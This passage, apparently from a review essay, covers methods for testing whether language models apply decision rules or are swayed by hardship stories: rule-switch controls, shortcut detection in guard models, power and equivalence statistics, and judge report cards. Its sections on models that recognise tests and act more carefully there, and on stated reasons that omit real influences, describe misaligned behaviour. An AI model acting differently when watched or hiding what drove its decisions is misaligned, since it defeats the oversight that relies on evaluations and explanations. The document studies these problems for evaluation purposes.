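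Researchers could repeat the test with a standard instead of a fixed limit. Both policies might allow returns within "a reasonable time", but one would name bereavement as a reason for allowing longer and the other would name travel. There would be no correct number of approvals, but a customer's bereavement should still matter more under the policy that names it. This version would cover close calls, which a test with fixed limits leaves out.

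### Experiments that come close

No experiment discussed so far has run this test with an identical hardship story. Chun and Elkins removed the rules that excluded hardship stories but did not add one that made hardship count. Posner and Saran came closer by telling GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, which did not change its verdicts. But the instruction was general and conflicted with the law the model had to apply, so a model that ignored it might still follow a clear rule on bereavement.

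Weng and colleagues switched the rule by giving each judge model the same record of an agent's behaviour under a strict policy and under a lenient one. Depending on the model, between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the judges did respond to the policy. They point out that a judge that ignored the policy would pass a test of harmless rewordings but fail this one. However, a judge that responded only to the policy's strict or lenient tone would pass both tests.

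Sadhu and colleagues removed that shortcut in a test that used numerical limits instead of hardship. They wrote 200 sets, each with two rules and two scenarios, so that every rule and every scenario led once to a violation and once to compliance. Random guessing gets all four combinations in a set right 6.25% of the time. Three guard models, which screen text for violations, each got all four right in at most 1% of the sets. They scored below chance because a detector that gives a scenario the same verdict under both rules can never get all four right.

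A small language model that had to answer in a single token also completed none of the sets. When it could reason before answering, it completed 74.4% of a sample of about 40 sets. The sample is small and the model used far more computation when reasoning, so this result shows that the task is solvable but not that reasoning is always necessary. Most of the systems tested were classifiers or small models, so the larger models that correctly applied Chun and Elkins's unusual loan and triage limits might do much better.

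The results are still a good reason to change the rule in any experiment on rule-following. Sadhu and colleagues also built a detector that distinguished violations from compliant cases very well, but removing the rules from its input caused no significant loss of accuracy in any of 20 regulatory fields. On four of seven public compliance benchmarks, a simple program that counted words could largely predict the answers without seeing the policy. Researchers should therefore check whether such a program can solve their cases before testing an expensive model.

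Certo had a near-perfect score on pairs that changed the situation but kept the rule. Rajput and colleagues would not describe it as following rules, because the pairs did not test a change of rule. They call changing the rule while holding the facts fixed "the decisive control". They had not yet run this control, but they propose to compare it with versions that delete or shuffle the rule.

### Supporting a claim of no effect

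A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that a story had no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect one. Power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size. Chun and Elkins report that their full set of 14,618 decisions had 80% power to detect a drift of 2.2 points.

An equivalence test addresses the question more directly. The researchers first choose an equivalence range, such as 3 points either side of zero. They can then claim that any effect is too small to matter only if the whole confidence interval lies inside that range. For two versions with the same approval rate *p* and *n* independent decisions each, the 95% interval extends on either side of the estimate by

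1.96 √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

At 50% approval, 2,134 decisions per version estimate the difference between two versions to within plus or minus 3 points. At 5% approval, about 406 per version give the same precision, so a claim of no effect needs far fewer decisions to support in clear-cut cases than in close calls.

Even 2,134 decisions would rarely support the claim at 50% approval, because an interval of plus or minus 3 points fits inside a range of plus or minus 3 points only if the estimate is exactly zero. Researchers need about 7,200 decisions per version to have a 90% chance of supporting the claim when the story has no effect. The rule-switch test compares one difference with another, so each of its four cells needs twice as many decisions.

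More runs can't make up for too few scenarios. A hardship story might raise approvals by 6 points in one scenario and lower them by 4 in another. If the true effects have a standard deviation of *τ* and the experiment uses *k* scenarios, the interval for the average effect extends by

1.96 √(*τ*²/*k* + 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the total number of decisions per version. Additional runs reduce the second term but not the first. The table uses 50% approval and a standard deviation of 5 points.

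| Decisions per version | Same effect in every scenario | Effects vary, 9 scenarios | Effects vary, 36 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,134 | ±3.0 | ±4.4 | ±3.4 |
| 7,200 | ±1.6 | ±3.7 | ±2.3 |
| Unlimited | ±0 | ±3.3 | ±1.6 |

With nine scenarios, the interval would not fit inside a 3-point range, however many runs the researchers did. With 36 scenarios and unlimited runs, they could support the claim about 90% of the time if the average effect were zero. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the standard deviation as known. If the researchers had to estimate it from nine scenarios, the ±3.3 would become about ±3.8.

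A standard deviation of 5 points is plausible for doubtful cases. In Chun and Elkins's three ambiguous scenarios, the drifts were 0, −0.6 and +8.2 points, with a standard deviation of 4.9, though some of that is sampling noise. Their nine clear-cut scenarios varied much less. They estimate that real differences between those nine account for 0% of the variation, but with so few scenarios the interval for that share extends to about 65%. Their narrow interval for the average drift is therefore good evidence about the nine scenarios, but weaker evidence about loans, triage and grade appeals in general.

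The same problem arises whenever decisions come in groups. Li and Ding collected 6,000 ratings from each judge in 200 batches. Decisions within a batch influenced each other, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole batches. Yao and colleagues resampled policies as well as runs. In their exact test on the averages for nine policies, the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/2⁹, or about 0.004, however many decisions they collect under each policy.

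Chun and Elkins rely mainly on a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. Theirs was 18.7, meaning the results were 18.7 times as probable if the stories had no effect as under an alternative based on the effects in human framing studies. The factor depends heavily on that alternative. When the estimated effect is near zero, the factor is roughly the effect size expected under the alternative divided by the standard error. From the same data, Chun and Elkins get a factor of 6.2 with an expected effect of about 0.1 (Cohen's *h*) and 62.5 with an expected effect of 1.0.

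With an alternative hypothesis that assumes an effect of 0.03, or about 1.4 percentage points here, the same calculation would give a Bayes factor of only about 2. The data are thus strong evidence against effects as large as those in people but weak evidence against very small ones. The equivalence test is more useful for a company that wants to know whether small effects remain, because its result doesn't depend on how large an effect somebody expected.

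The equivalence range also needs a justification. Chun and Elkins chose 3 percentage points because they consider it stricter than the tolerances that lenders, emergency departments and universities already accept. That seems reasonable for an average over many decisions. But if a desk wrongly approves 1% of late requests and bereavement letters raise that to 4%, wrong approvals quadruple even though the drift is only 3 points. For clear-cut refusals, a narrower range or a limit on the error rate itself would be safer.

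### Evidence hidden in stories

A hardship story can legitimately change a decision if it contains relevant evidence. A patient's account of distress may point to a real symptom. Chun and Elkins acknowledge that a loan applicant who describes months of unpaid bills has revealed something about the risk of lending to her, and they tried to write stories with no bearing on the decision criteria.

People who know the rule but not the purpose of the experiment could check each story for evidence before any model sees it. If reading the story would change their decision, the story isn't a pure sympathy cue. The rule-switch test also helps. For example, a letter that hints at fraud should lower approval under both policies, so much of its effect cancels out when researchers compare them. Less of the effect cancels out if approval is already near zero under one policy, because it can't fall much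 further there.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model may also treat an obvious experiment differently from an ordinary request. A prompt that labels a story as an inadmissible narrative, or sets a desperate plea against a baseball score, does not look much like a real refund request. If the model is more careful when a prompt looks like a test, the experiment will underestimate how often stories change its decisions in practice. Chun and Elkins's result held without the most conspicuous label, but the scenarios were still synthetic and neatly organised.

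A model that recognises an experiment could apply the rule carefully there and less carefully in ordinary work. Switching the rule doesn't solve this problem, since the model could apply both versions carefully during the experiment. A company could test for this by placing invented requests among real ones, in the same format, and comparing the results with those from an obviously artificial version. Nobody should carry out the decisions on the invented requests, but nothing in the model's input should reveal that.

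### Reasons that leave out the cue

A model's explanation of its decision is a poor substitute for comparing its decisions across versions of a case. Chun and Elkins searched the models' reasons for 847 emotional words from the stories and found none used as grounds for a decision. The models also had a separate field for inadmissible facts they had ignored. Emotional material appeared there in 53.9% of responses to cases with a story and 4.8% of those without, so the models had evidently detected many of the stories. The approval rates show that the stories had little effect. The stated reasons can't show this, because a model can leave out a real influence, as the federal judges apparently did.

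In the refund experiment, Yao and colleagues automatically checked whether DeepSeek's reasons quoted facts found only in the past cases. The check flagged 48 of 2,340 decisions, or about 2%, while changing the decisions recorded in the past cases shifted approvals by 41.7 points on average. The check would not flag a reason that mentioned "similar past cases" without quoting one. An auditor who searched the reasons for copied details would miss nearly all of the effect.

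A system can also cite the right rule while its verdict hardly depends on that rule. Latent Policy Guard, one of the systems that Sadhu and colleagues tested, correctly identified the position of the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time. When they replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct, the system changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases.

### What a developer could publish

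Weng and colleagues propose that anyone who uses a model as a judge publish a *Judge Card*, a short report on how the judge responds to changes in its policy. The card lists the effect of harmless rewordings, the share of verdict changes that go in the expected direction when the policy becomes more lenient, and the share of all verdict changes that occur in clear cases after a harmless rewording. It also records the model version, the date and the number of reruns, because a result for one version may not apply to the next.

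The card combines the three measures in a score from 0 to 1, and the judges that Weng and colleagues tested scored between 0.03 and 0.70. The separate measures are more useful than the score, because the weights used to combine them are a matter of choice. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, changed its judgments no more often after harmless rewordings than in reruns, but 31% of the changes it did make were of the kind that Weng and colleagues consider unreasonable. A company choosing a model for a refund desk would want to know both results.

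A developer could publish a similar card for a model that decides requests, with the rule-switch test in place of the change from strict to lenient. The card should list results for clear-cut cases and close calls separately, with the number of scenarios behind each figure. Rajput and colleagues set a useful example by stating in their paper that Certo had not yet undergone the test that could show it was using the rule.
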